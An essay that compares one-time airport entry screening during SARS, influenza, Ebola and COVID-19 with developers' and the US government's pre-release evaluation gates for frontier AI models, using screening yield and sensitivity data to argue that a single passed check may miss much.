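# What one-time entry screening teaches about gating AI releases on pre-release evaluations

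## What are entry screening and release gates, and why compare them?

Entry screening is a public-health measure in which officials check travellers once, on arrival in a country, for infection or possible exposure. Governments used it against severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) in 2003, pandemic influenza in 2009 and Ebola from 2014. A release gate is a newer kind of rule, from the artificial intelligence industry. It lets a developer release a model to the public only if the model's results on pre-release evaluations, or the safeguards those results call for, are good enough. These evaluations test the model for dangerous abilities and behaviour.

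In both entry screening and release gating, someone decides whether to let through something that will be harder to control afterwards, based largely on a check made at one moment. Epidemiologists have spent two decades counting what border checks find, which is usually very little, and what they miss. Release gates are only a few years old and have no such record. The border figures could help us judge how far to trust a passed evaluation, but only to the extent that the two checks are alike.

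### The check at the border

Officials running an entry screening programme first decide whether to screen every arriving passenger, only those on certain routes, or only those who have recently been in an affected area. *Exit and Entry Screening Practices for Infectious Diseases among Travelers* (Mouchtouri, Christoforidou and colleagues, 2019), a review of published practice, describes the two steps that usually follow. In primary screening, staff, who need no medical training, look for visible signs of illness, take travellers' temperatures and give them a questionnaire about symptoms and possible exposure. Travellers who show symptoms or may have been exposed to the infection go on to secondary screening, and the rest enter the country. In secondary screening, people with medical or public-health training interview the travellers at length, take their temperatures again, examine them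 and run laboratory tests.

A traveller found to be ill may face treatment and isolation. One who is well but may have caught the infection may face quarantine, staying apart from others until the danger of falling ill has passed. Exit screening is the same check made before departure, and the World Health Organization has at times recommended it to countries with outbreaks.

Only travellers flagged by the crude first test get the better laboratory test. An infected traveller who has a normal temperature and ticks "no" on the form is never tested in the laboratory.

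### How to score a check

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 travellers land and ten of them are infected. Primary screening flags some travellers and lets the rest through. The laboratory then correctly identifies which of the flagged travellers are infected.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Not infected | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 103 | 897 | 1,000 |

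Prevalence is the share of the group that is infected, here 10 of 1,000, or 1%. Sensitivity is the share of infected people whom the check flags, here 4 of 10, or 40%. Specificity is the share of uninfected people whom it lets through, here 891 of 990, or 90%. Yield is the number of cases found divided by the number of people screened, here 4 in 1,000, or 0.4%. In the table, 99 of the 103 flagged travellers are uninfected, which is why programmes need a second step.

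Yield is the easiest of the four to publish, because a health ministry can work it out from its own airport records. It is also the one that says least about the quality of the check, because it mixes two things together:

yield = prevalence × sensitivity

In the table, the yield is 1% × 40% = 0.4%. If the ministry published only this figure, readers couldn't tell whether it was low because the check was poor or because few travellers were infected. A perfect check of 1,000 travellers would yield 0.4% if four were infected. A check with 4% sensitivity would yield the same if 100 were infected, but it would miss 96 of them.

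To tell these apart, someone has to find the infected people the check missed, using a source of information other than the check. Mouchtouri and colleagues looked to national surveillance data for this, comparing the cases that screening found with all the cases a country reported while the screening was running.

AI test results can mislead readers in the same way. If a developer announces that its last ten models all scored below the danger threshold, readers can't tell from that alone whether the models were harmless or the tests were too insensitive to detect danger.

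### A developer's own gate

A release gate is also a chain of steps. The developer decides which models the rule covers, evaluates them and compares the results with a threshold. The developer can release a model that falls below the threshold. For a model above it, the developer adds safeguards or delays release, then judges whether the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after those measures, is acceptable.

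OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, is a recent example. OpenAI says it wrote the framework to show how its practices meet new legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026). The framework covers risks of severe harm, such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It lists four sources of such harm: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over a model.

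OpenAI has drawn up risk tiers for most of these categories. In the cyber category, a model at Tier 2 gives small organisations a substantial boost, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. At Tier 3, a model equipped with tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems with no human help, or can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal. Before deployment, OpenAI runs a set of evaluations that it can repeat at scale with few resources. The scores are proxies, and OpenAI decides in advance which ones would suggest that a model may have reached a new tier. A high score does not prove that the model has reached the tier, though a low score can help rule it out.

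So the company also draws on slower evidence from red-teaming, in which human experts try to make the model misbehave, and from expert consultations and resource-intensive third-party evaluations. Airport screening similarly combines a quick, broad test with a slower, narrower one. However, OpenAI can examine a model more closely even if its scores are low, whereas a traveller with a normal temperature and a clean questionnaire leaves without further checks. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out.

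If the residual risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further safeguards bring the risk down. If the risk is acceptable, the company records its reasoning and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. OpenAI bases the decision on what it calls a holistic judgment of the evidence, not on any single score. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an older document from April 2025 that remains in force alongside the new one, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Laws now back parts of this process, but the company still sets the tiers, weighs the evidence and sells the product.

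OpenAI's own statements point to two limits of its release gate. The first concerns elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to bring out the most a model can do in a test. OpenAI treats the result of a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use, because people keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities. The second is that the gate hardly covers manipulation, a risk for which OpenAI thinks monitoring after deployment may work better than evaluations before it.

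A gate can also apply before release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, but one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, regardless of release plans. A real case came in August 2026, when eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* described the company rebuilding its controls and keeping advanced training paused in the meantime.

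### The American government's check

The US government has been adding its own check. The National Institute of Standards and Technology already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. The government signed similar testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

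Under the order, agencies build a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of AI models and set a threshold on it. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development passes that threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides. If the director decides that it does, the model is a "covered frontier model", and the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose these partners together. The 30 days are counted back from the partners' access, which may come well before the public's. The benchmark measures only hacking ability, so being able to help a novice make a biological weapon would not make a model covered.

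All of this is voluntary. The order contains no rule about what follows a bad result, and it expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. On paper, then, a developer could release a model that did badly in the review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists some ways the review itself could fall short: major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too brief to find the problem.

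The government has been less relaxed in practice than on paper. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted entities (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). Earlier that month the government had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a ban that the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The June episodes give that view some support, though both came before the government had finished its testing framework. They show that officials were willing to restrict a model, but not that test results will determine when they do so.

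The White House completed that framework at the start of August and has kept it private. The benchmark and the threshold are classified. The framework itself is not classified, but an official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Most of what outsiders know comes from leaks. Sources told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it defines neither phrase clearly. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the review, the developer would restrict its own employees' access to the model and log who used it. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they mean to release. This is sensible because a test of an early version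 may miss abilities that later training adds.

In mid-October the framework was still unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the models it covers among the things the public did not know. One reason to keep the benchmark secret is that publishing a hacking test would help developers train to it and might help attackers too. But the NSA's director both helps set the standard and rules on whether a model meets it, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside is in a position to catch errors. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres as independent assessors. In the terms of the table above, outsiders cannot learn even the yield of this check, let alone its sensitivity.

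The latest changes concern the companies' internal controls. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that each company is to adopt "robust internal controls", hire an independent auditor to assess whether they work, and set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports. The accord leaves open the possibility of making these steps law. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on 3 December the signatories and the government's AI task force agreed on deadlines, and that the companies are to hire their auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model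 safety’*, reports that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January. The accord remains nonbinding. Its auditors would examine how well a company runs its checks, which is useful but different from deciding whether a particular model may be released.

### The comparison as a claim

The comparison pairs the traveller with the model, the infection with the dangerous property, the border with release, and follow-up after arrival with surveillance after release. Each pair can be disputed, but if they hold, whatever makes a single border check miss infections should also make a single round of evaluations miss dangerous models, and passing its own gate provides a developer with less safety than it may think.

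An airport handles thousands of travellers, most of whom have little effect on an epidemic, whereas a developer releases a few major models a year, each of which may serve millions of people. Sensitivity can still be defined for release gates, as the share of dangerous models that a check flags. But a dozen cases are too few to measure that share with much confidence.

Infection is even harder to match to a property of an AI model. A person either carries a virus or does not, and a laboratory test can usually determine which. A model's skill at hacking comes in degrees and depends on the tools and prompts that a tester supplies, and a company or an agency decides what level counts as dangerous. No equivalent of the laboratory test exists to check the evaluation's result. However, a developer can reduce the danger by putting safeguards around a dangerous model and then release it, an option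 that a border doctor does not have with an infected traveler.

Releasing a model is also more gradual than crossing a border. Staff may use the model inside the company for months, then the government may see it, then trusted partners, then everyone. The developer's own evaluation is closer to exit screening, because the check happens where the model comes from and the developer has its own reasons to want a clean result. The federal review is closer to entry screening.

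Health officials can follow up with a traveller by phoning a week later to ask about a fever. Similarly, a developer can watch a closed model on its own servers and withdraw it. It can do neither reliably with an open-weight model, whose parameters other people have already downloaded, so it has to rely almost entirely on the check before release. The White House left open-weight models out of its framework.

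## What has one-time entry screening achieved?

Entry screening has found very few infected people. In the nine programmes below, officials checked about five million arriving travellers between 2003 and 2020, and laboratories confirmed 25 infections among those the officials picked out. Gostic, Kucharski and Lloyd-Smith (2015) compiled the SARS figures for Australia and Singapore in *Effectiveness of traveller screening for emerging pathogens is shaped by epidemiology*. Most of the other figures come from evaluations by people at agencies that ran or supported the screening, which makes their unflattering conclusions easier to believe.

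| Programme | Period | Screened on arrival | Referred for a closer check | Confirmed cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, Australia | Apr–Jun 2003 | 1,840,000 | 794 | 0 |
| SARS, Singapore | Mar–May 2003 | 442,973 | 136 or 176 | 0 |
| SARS, Toronto | May–Jul 2003 | 349,754 | 1,264 | 0 |
| Influenza, Auckland | Apr–Jun 2009 | 456,518 | 406 | 4 |
| Influenza, Sydney | Apr–Jun 2009 | 625,147 | 5,845 | 3 |
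| Influenza, Tokyo (Narita) | Apr–Jun 2009 | 471,733 | 805 | 9 |
| Ebola, United States | Oct–Nov 2014 | 1,993 | 86 | 0 |
| Ebola, Freetown | Sep 2014–Feb 2016 | 82,162 | 0 | 0 |
| COVID-19, United States | Jan–Sep 2020 | 766,044 | 298 | 9 |

The referral column counts different groups of passengers. Sydney's 5,845 were all those with symptoms or a fever, while Tokyo's 805 were only those who took a rapid influenza test. Published accounts disagree about Singapore. Gostic and colleagues list 15 positives for Tokyo, but those are rapid-test results. *Fever screening during the influenza (H1N1-2009) pandemic at Narita International Airport, Japan* (Nishiura and Kamiya, 2011) reports only ten confirmed cases of the pandemic strain, one of them in a traveller who was well on arrival and fell ill in quarantine.

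The zero detections for SARS are weaker evidence against screening than they seem, because there were few cases to find. Singapore's six known imported cases all arrived before airport screening began, so screeners missed no known case. *Border Screening for SARS* (St. John, King and colleagues, 2005) reports that five people with SARS entered Canada from March through May 2003, and none had symptoms while passing through an airport. At that rate, about one air traveller in a million would have been infected, so even a perfect test of Toronto's 349,754 arrivals would probably have found no cases.

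Taiwan provided a harder test because it quarantined travellers from affected areas, so it learned which of them fell ill. *Public Health Interventions and SARS Spread, 2003*, a review for the World Health Organization (Bell, 2004), reports that doctors there diagnosed probable or suspected SARS in 21 of 80,813 quarantined arrivals. Thermal scanners, which read skin temperature from a distance, had picked out none of the 21 at the airport. Some of the 21 may not have had SARS, and many may not yet have had a fever when they were scanned. Still, missing all 21 is better evidence of how well the scanners worked than finding no cases among millions of mostly healthy people.

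The Ebola figures come from Wickramage (2019), *Airport Entry and Exit Screening during the Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak*. Staff at Freetown's airport in Sierra Leone referred nobody on entry. On exit they screened 84,080 people, flagged ten and stopped five of them from flying, all of whom had malaria. Two foreign health workers who had caught Ebola passed the exit check and fell ill after reaching their destinations. Both declared on their forms that they had treated Ebola patients, but neither had the fever or symptoms that would have kept them off the plane. Two cases are too few to estimate a miss rate.

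### Estimating sensitivity in Auckland

Researchers can estimate a screening programme's sensitivity from its yield, as a study at Auckland airport shows. In *Screening for Influenza A(H1N1)pdm09, Auckland International Airport, New Zealand*, Hale, Hoskins and Baker (2012) evaluated the airport's screening during the 2009 influenza pandemic. The screening was light. Cabin crew asked passengers with symptoms to come forward, signs at a checkpoint repeated the request, and health officials watched people walk past and approached anyone who looked ill. Officials did not scan passengers for fever or question every passenger.

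Of 456,518 travellers, 406 went on to a medical assessment. Staff took swabs from the 109 who met the official definition of a suspected case. Hale and colleagues could trace 89 of the laboratory results. Four were positive, or about one detected case per 114,000 travellers.

To calculate sensitivity, they also needed the number of infected people who had passed through the airport, including those nobody noticed. They estimated it from three figures. Laboratories confirmed 312 cases across New Zealand during the screening period, 32 of the first 100 people with the infection had caught it abroad, and 69% of international travellers to New Zealand arrived at Auckland.

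expected infected travellers = 312 × 0.32 × 0.69 ≈ 69

sensitivity = 4 ÷ 69 ≈ 5.8%

The 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance, runs from 2.3% to 14.0%.

All three inputs are uncertain. The 312 includes only people who got a test, and many travellers with a mild illness would never have seen a doctor. If the true number of infected arrivals was three times the estimate, sensitivity would be about 2%. The 32% is probably too high, because the share of cases caught abroad would have dropped as the virus spread inside the country. Halving it would put sensitivity at nearly 12%. The 69% depends on the assumption that infected travellers used Auckland as often as everyone else did. One of the 20 missing swab results might also have been positive, which would raise the estimate to about 7%.

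The confidence interval covers none of these problems. It accounts for the small number of cases found but assumes that the figure of 69 infected arrivals is correct. Hale and colleagues thought the true sensitivity was probably lower than 5.8%, but could not show it. Their main finding would hold even if the 69 were far off. The screeners would have caught half of the infected arrivals only if there had been just eight.

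Hale and colleagues could compare the airport's results with a national case count. A developer that never looks for dangerous models after release has no such count to compare with its pre-release evaluations.

### Other airports in 2009

Sydney's result was similar. *Airport arrivals screening during pandemic (H1N1) 2009 influenza in New South Wales* (Gunaratnam, Tobin and colleagues, 2014) identified 45 people with infections caught abroad who had probably come through the airport during screening. Screeners had found three of them, a sensitivity of 6.67% (95% interval 1.40% to 18.27%). Unlike Auckland's estimate, this one doesn't extrapolate from the first 100 cases, but it also leaves out people who were never diagnosed. Sydney also had thermal scanners, which picked out only 11 of the 1,296 passengers who needed further assessment. Of the 557 laboratory-confirmed cases in the state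 in those weeks, airport screening found three, compared with 290 found by emergency departments and 135 by general practices.

Japan put in far more effort. For the first few weeks, quarantine officers boarded flights from Mexico, the United States and Canada and pointed handheld scanners at passengers before letting them off. *Assessment of Border Control Measures and Community Containment Measures Used in Japan* (Sakaguchi, Tsunoda and colleagues, 2012) reports nine cases found on entry at Narita. Health authorities around the country later found 141 infected people who had recently been abroad, 24 of whom already had symptoms on arrival. Five of those 24 had tested negative on a rapid test during entry screening. The 141 may include people who landed at other airports, so we can't calculate Narita's sensitivity from these figures, but the screeners clearly missed many travellers who were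 already ill.

China reported much better results. Yu, Cauchemez and colleagues (2012), in *Transmission Dynamics, Border Entry Screening, and School Holidays*, examined 932 confirmed cases linked to international travel and found that border staff had caught 37% of them. Staff caught 74% of those whose symptoms began on or before the day of arrival. Yu and colleagues call 37% an upper limit because the count excludes infected travellers who were never diagnosed. Entry screening in Hong Kong also found about a third of confirmed imported cases.

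Undiagnosed travellers are missing from the Auckland and Sydney figures as well, so they don't explain why China's figure is some six times higher. Effort probably explains part of the difference with Auckland, but it can't explain all of it, given how hard the staff at Narita worked. The rules for testing may matter too. In China, a recent traveller could count as a suspected case with one symptom, such as a cough or a sore throat, while Narita's officers generally required two symptoms or a temperature above 38°C before giving a rapid test. Nobody has separated these causes, so it would be wrong to treat 6% as a fixed rate for border screening.

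### The American COVID-19 programme

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began screening passengers from Wuhan at three airports on 17 January 2020. It later added travellers from the rest of mainland China, Iran, Brazil and much of Europe, and expanded to 15 airports. Customs officers picked out people who had been in a listed country during the previous 14 days. Screeners gave these travellers the usual first check, collected their contact details and sent them to a medical officer at the airport if they seemed ill or reported an exposure.

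*Risk Assessment and Management of COVID-19 Among Travelers* (Dollard, Griffin and colleagues, 2020) reports that of 766,044 people screened, 298 met the criteria for an assessment, 35 had a laboratory test and nine tested positive, or about one in 85,000 people screened. The authorities learned of another 14 infected travellers from other sources, six from airlines and airport staff and eight from notices about people who had already tested positive.

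The CDC paid the Department of Homeland Security about $57 million to support the operation, on top of its own staff, equipment and quarantine costs. About 750 screeners were working at the peak in March. The $57 million alone comes to more than $6 million per case found, though it also helped pay for giving out health advice and collecting contact details. Canada spent about C$7.55 million on airport measures against SARS and found no cases. In Sydney, staffing the airport clinics cost about A$50,000 per case.

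The count of nine is certainly an underestimate, because most of the people referred were never tested, partly because tests were scarce, and screeners did not refer everyone with symptoms. Dollard and colleagues could not estimate the screening's sensitivity, because the United States had no system for identifying which of the COVID-19 cases reported by states were in international travellers. Low prevalence may partly explain the low yield, especially in the first weeks.

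The CDC stopped the programme on 14 September 2020. By then it knew that people without symptoms could spread the virus and that its symptoms looked like those of many other illnesses. It concluded that checking for symptoms was an ineffective way to find cases and not worth the resources. It switched to advising travellers, responding to visibly ill passengers and encouraging tests before and after travel.

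### What passed through to Colorado

Colorado's health department and the CDC later compared the records of 8,272 screened travellers bound for Colorado between January and July 2020 with the state's 60,561 recorded COVID-19 cases (Shaum, Harlow and colleagues, 2023, *COVID-19 cases reported in Colorado following screening at selected US airports*). A computer search on names, birth dates, phone numbers and addresses found 949 possible matches. Two investigators checked each one by hand and accepted 80. In 14 of these, the traveller had a confirmed infection that began or was detected within 14 days of arrival.

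All 14 had gone through airport screening. Ten had symptoms or a positive sample only after they reached the United States. The other four said their symptoms began on the day they arrived. Shaum and colleagues fairly count these four as cases that symptom screening failed to detect, but the screeners may not have made a mistake. The records give the date symptoms started but not the hour, so some of the four may have felt well at the airport and ill by the evening.

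Fourteen infected travellers among Colorado's 8,272 is about one in 590, whereas the national programme found one in 85,000. If travellers to other states had been infected at Colorado's rate, about 1,300 of the 766,044 people screened would have been infected, and screeners would have found fewer than 1% of them. This estimate is rough because Colorado's travellers were not a random sample, and 13 of the 14 arrived in March, when Europe was the centre of the pandemic.

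The count of 14 could also be too high or too low. Some of these people may have caught the virus in Colorado after landing, and a few may have tested positive from an old infection. But tests were hard to get in Colorado that spring, mild cases often went unrecorded, and mistyped names and addresses would have hidden real matches. A similar exercise in California found only three cases among 12,061 travellers, but it ended in mid-March. The Colorado study is good evidence that infected people got through screening, but it doesn't reliably show how many.

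### Did screening buy time?

Many governments hoped only to delay an epidemic, and for that a check need not catch everyone. If infections abroad are growing exponentially, stopping a fixed share of infected arrivals postpones the moment when a given number have got in:

delay = doubling time × log₂(1 ÷ share still getting in)

Stopping half of the infected arrivals therefore delays the outbreak by one doubling time, and stopping three quarters delays it by two. At Auckland's 5.8%, the delay is less than a tenth of a doubling time.

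For China, Yu and colleagues assumed a doubling time of 8.7 days and that catching 37% of imported cases cut transmission from them by 37%. They put the delay at 4 days, though the formula gives nearly 6 with the same inputs. Both figures are best cases because they assume the upper limit for detection and perfect isolation of everyone caught. They also point out that the epidemic followed a fairly similar course in the United Kingdom, which the virus reached at about the same time and which did not screen at the border.

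*Entry screening to delay local transmission of 2009 pandemic influenza A (H1N1)* (Cowling, Lau and colleagues, 2010) compared 26 countries and territories by the time between their first confirmed imported case and their first confirmed local case with no known link to travel. This time was on average 7 to 12 days longer in places that screened, depending on the screening method, but every confidence interval includes zero. Symptom checks had the largest apparent benefit, and their interval runs from 2 days less delay to 27 days more.

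Only five of the 26 countries did no screening, so one or two unusual countries could shift the result. That may have happened, because the median interval was 22 days both for the countries that did not screen and for those that used at least one of the three main methods. A country that screens may also discover its first imported case sooner, which lengthens the interval even if the virus spreads no more slowly. Countries that screened may have been better at other measures, such as isolating patients, or they may have noticed local spread sooner, which would shorten the interval. The estimate of 7 to 12 days is weak, and Cowling and colleagues say that screening did not lead to substantial delays.

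A week's delay can still be useful if a health service uses it to prepare. Cowling and colleagues add that a delay may do harm if it pushes the epidemic into winter, when influenza spreads more easily.

### Deterrence, advice and contact details

Screening can deter ill people from travelling. Someone with a fever who hears about airport screening may postpone the trip, and screeners never count that person. If deterrence worked perfectly, screeners would find no ill travellers, so finding few cases doesn't rule out deterrence.

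There is little direct evidence that screening deters people from travelling. Bell reports that after the World Health Organization recommended exit screening for SARS in March 2003, nobody documented further spread through air travel from the countries that adopted it, but other control measures were taking effect at the same time. He also cites anecdotes that exit checks deterred local residents planning a trip abroad more than ill visitors trying to get home. Screening did not deter everyone. In May 2009 a father flew from the United States to Tokyo with his five-year-old son, whom a doctor had already diagnosed with pandemic influenza. Japanese officers found them both infected on arrival.

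Health advice has slightly better support. During the SARS outbreak, Thailand printed a million notices telling travellers about the disease, and its health ministry linked 24 suspected or probable cases directly to them. Thermal scanners in Canada, mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore checked 35.7 million entering travellers and found no cases. This is not a fair comparison of notices and scanners, because Bell got the Thai figures from a ministry official and not all the cases were confirmed. But it does suggest that telling travellers what to watch for can help find some cases at far lower cost.

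Screening also lets officials find out where travellers are going. In Canada, getting contact details for the passengers on a flight had taken weeks, and a form that they filled in before landing cut this to two days. In the United States, 98.1% of the records that staff collected by hand had both a phone number and an address. After the programme ended, only 22% of the records that airlines sent electronically had both. These more complete records are the clearest measured benefit of the American programme, but many went unused. The CDC passed on details for only about 68% of the travellers, six states opted out of receiving any, and health departments were too busy to contact most of the people on their lists.

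### Why the reviews differ

Ryu, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Nonpharmaceutical Measures for Pandemic Influenza in Nonhealthcare Settings*, concluded that the evidence does not support entry screening as an efficient or effective measure against influenza. The review found only four relevant studies. Two were simulations, and the other two gave the 4-day and 7-to-12-day estimates. The review is a sensible reading of these studies but adds no new evidence, and it rates the existing evidence as weak.

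Mouchtouri and colleagues reviewed screening for SARS, influenza and Ebola, and found yields at or close to zero. They judged screening more favourably because they gave weight to its side effects, including deterrence, public awareness and keeping flights to affected countries running, though they acknowledged that these are difficult to assess. They also favoured exit screening in affected areas, as one measure among several. The two reviews disagree more about how much credit to give screening for benefits that hardly anyone has measured than about what it found.

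*Effectiveness of Point of Entry Health Screening Measures among Travelers* (Kakulu, Kimaro and Mpolya, 2024), which covers COVID-19, is the most favourable review. It reports detection rates of 2% to 77.9% in observational studies and delays of 7 to 32 days. Much of the difference from the other reviews comes from what it counts as screening. Fourteen of its 20 observational studies involved testing travellers for the virus, which can find people with no symptoms. The delay estimates come largely from models, some of which add quarantine or assume that screeners can find 90% of infected travellers who have no symptoms.

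The 77.9% matches the result from an Italian seaport, where rapid tests led to 212 confirmed cases among 272 suspected ones. That result is the share of suspected people who were infected. It is not a sensitivity, because it leaves out infected passengers whom nobody suspected. Three studies in the review compare border screening with other ways of finding cases. Border checks found 32.7% of imported cases in Taiwan and 35% of the first 100 cases in Zambia. In the third study, screeners checked 165,882 travellers and found no cases, while the disease surveillance programme found 49.

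## Why does a single check at the border miss most infections?

A symptom check catches an infected traveller only if two things happen. The infection has to be producing a sign, such as a fever, at the moment of the check, and the scanner or the screener has to notice it. If 100 infected people land, 60 of them have a fever and the scanner flags 80% of fevers, the check catches 48. In general:

overall sensitivity = share visible at the time of the check × share of visible cases the instrument flags

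Nishiura and Kamiya describe the sensitivity of fever screening at Narita as a product of this kind. Because the two shares multiply, the check can't catch a larger share of infected travelers than the smaller of the two. Even a perfect scanner would miss 40 people in the example. Better equipment raises only the second share. The first depends on the disease and on how soon after infection people travel, which an airport can't control.

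### No symptoms yet, or none at all

The visible share is itself a product. Some infected people never develop symptoms, and the others show nothing until their incubation period ends:

share visible = share who ever develop symptoms × share of those who are past incubation

In the first weeks of COVID-19, Quilty, Clifford and colleagues (2020) estimated how many infected travellers airport screening would miss, in *Effectiveness of airport screening at detecting travellers infected with novel coronavirus (2019-nCoV)*. They simulated 100 infected travellers on a 12-hour journey, about the time from Beijing to London. They assumed that 83% would develop symptoms, on average 5.2 days after infection, and would need hospital care an average of 9.1 days after symptoms began. Travellers were equally likely to depart at any moment before needing hospital care. The simulation also assumed that everyone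 with symptoms had a fever and that the scanner flagged 86% of them.

With no exit check, entry screening in this model catches 53 of the 100. From that we can work out how many were past incubation:

0.53 = 0.83 × share past incubation × 0.86

share past incubation = 0.53 ÷ (0.83 × 0.86) ≈ 0.74

About three-quarters of those who would ever fall ill had done so by the time they landed, so the share of infected travellers who were visibly ill on arrival was 0.83 × 0.74, or roughly 61%. The scanner then missed some of those.

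The 53 is probably a little high, because it equals what the model's exit and entry checks catch together, and one check should catch fewer people than two. The timing inputs point to about 48. If people are equally likely to fly at any point in the 14.3 days between infection and hospital, 64% are past incubation at departure and about 67% on arrival half a day later. The share caught on arrival is then 0.83 × 0.67 × 0.86 ≈ 0.48. With either figure, a good scanner misses around half of infections.

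The 83% is less certain because it comes from one family cluster, in which one of six infected people had no symptoms. *Estimated effectiveness of symptom and risk screening* (Gostic, Gomez and colleagues, 2020) cites a later estimate that 34.6% of infections on a cruise ship quarantined off Japan were without symptoms. Using that figure in the calculation above lowers the number of infections caught from 53 to about 42.

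The length of incubation relative to the illness that follows matters most. Quilty and colleagues calculated that, even if everyone developed symptoms and the scanner never failed, screening would catch more than 90% of infected travellers only if incubation were about a tenth as long as the time from first symptoms to severe disease. For COVID-19 it was more than half as long. Ebola is even harder to catch this way. In the figures that Gostic and colleagues used in 2015, Ebola patients had an average incubation of 9.1 days and reached hospital five days after their first symptoms, so they had no symptoms for nearly two-thirds of the time in which they could have flown.

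*Estimating the effectiveness of syndromic screening at airports for Bundibugyo ebolavirus disease* (2026) applies a similar model to the 2026 Ebola outbreak, which was caused by the Bundibugyo virus. It estimates that 65% of infected travellers would arrive undetected, even with both exit and entry checks at 86% sensitivity. The range is wide, from 38% to 76%, because the figures for incubation and illness come from a single outbreak in 2012.

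### Imperfect scanners and missing fevers

The 86% comes from *Thermal Image Scanning for Influenza Border Screening* (Priest, Duncan and colleagues, 2011). In the southern winter of 2008, the researchers scanned 1,275 travellers arriving in Christchurch, New Zealand, from Australia, then took each person's temperature with an ear thermometer and swabbed them for influenza. Seven travellers had a temperature of 37.8°C or more. The scanner flagged six of them, and one more miss would have lowered the figure to 71%.

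Priest and colleagues had also picked the alarm threshold to get as close as possible to 85% sensitivity, so the 86% partly reflects that choice. The choice lowered specificity to 71%. The alarm went off for 29% of the travellers, and they estimated that only 1.5% of the people flagged in ordinary traffic would have a fever.

False alarms are a bigger problem when infection is rare. In June 2026, the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) expected one infected person per 24,000 travellers from the Bundibugyo outbreak region (*Estimation of the importation risk of Bundibugyo virus into the EU/EEA*). A scanner with 71% specificity would flag about 7,000 of those travellers and might well miss the one who was infected.

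A bigger problem is that many infected travellers have no fever. Of the 30 Christchurch travellers whose swabs showed influenza, 27 had symptoms, but none had a temperature of 37.8°C or higher and only two reached 37.5°C. Quilty and colleagues' assumption that everyone with symptoms has a fever is therefore generous to screening, at least for influenza. Most of the 30 had influenza B, which causes fever less often than influenza A, and their flights lasted only three or four hours. But Priest and colleagues also cite a review of experiments in which researchers deliberately infected volunteers. About 30% of the infections caused no symptoms, and only 35% of the people with symptoms had a temperature above 37.8°C. On those figures, only about a quarter of infected people (0.70 × 0.35) would ever have a fever that a scanner could detect.

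At Narita in 2009, two of nine travellers (22%) with confirmed pandemic influenza had a temperature of 38°C or more on arrival. In a later group of passengers, the airport's scanners detected 51% of those with a temperature that high. If both figures held generally, fever screening alone would find about 11% of cases like these (0.22 × 0.51). Both figures are uncertain, because the first comes from only nine people and the second from an atypical group, most of whom a scanner had already picked out. Still, 11% is much closer than the simulation's 53% to what airports achieved in 2009.

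### Hidden symptoms and unknown exposure

Five of the nine Narita travellers had taken cold medicine containing a fever reducer, starting between 20 hours and two days before landing. They may just have wanted to feel better on the flight. Nishiura and Kamiya compare the 22% of Narita travellers who had a fever with 94% of American patients, and suggest that medicine accounted for the difference. That seems too strong, because people with high fevers are less likely to fly, and only one of the three Narita travellers who had taken no medicine had a fever.

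Other travellers conceal illness on purpose. Mabey, Edmunds and Flasche (2014), in *Expert BMJ editorial on airport screening for Ebola*, point out that passengers who admit to symptoms can expect a long delay or a refusal to board, so they have a strong reason to deny them and take an aspirin. In 2020, the Chinese embassy in Paris tracked down a woman who had boasted on social media of getting past airport checks by taking medicine to lower her fever, according to a news report that Gostic and colleagues cite.

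Asking about exposure gets around some of this. A person who nursed an Ebola patient last week can say so while still feeling perfectly well. But the questionnaire has its own pair of shares:

share caught by questionnaire = share who know they were exposed × share of those who admit it

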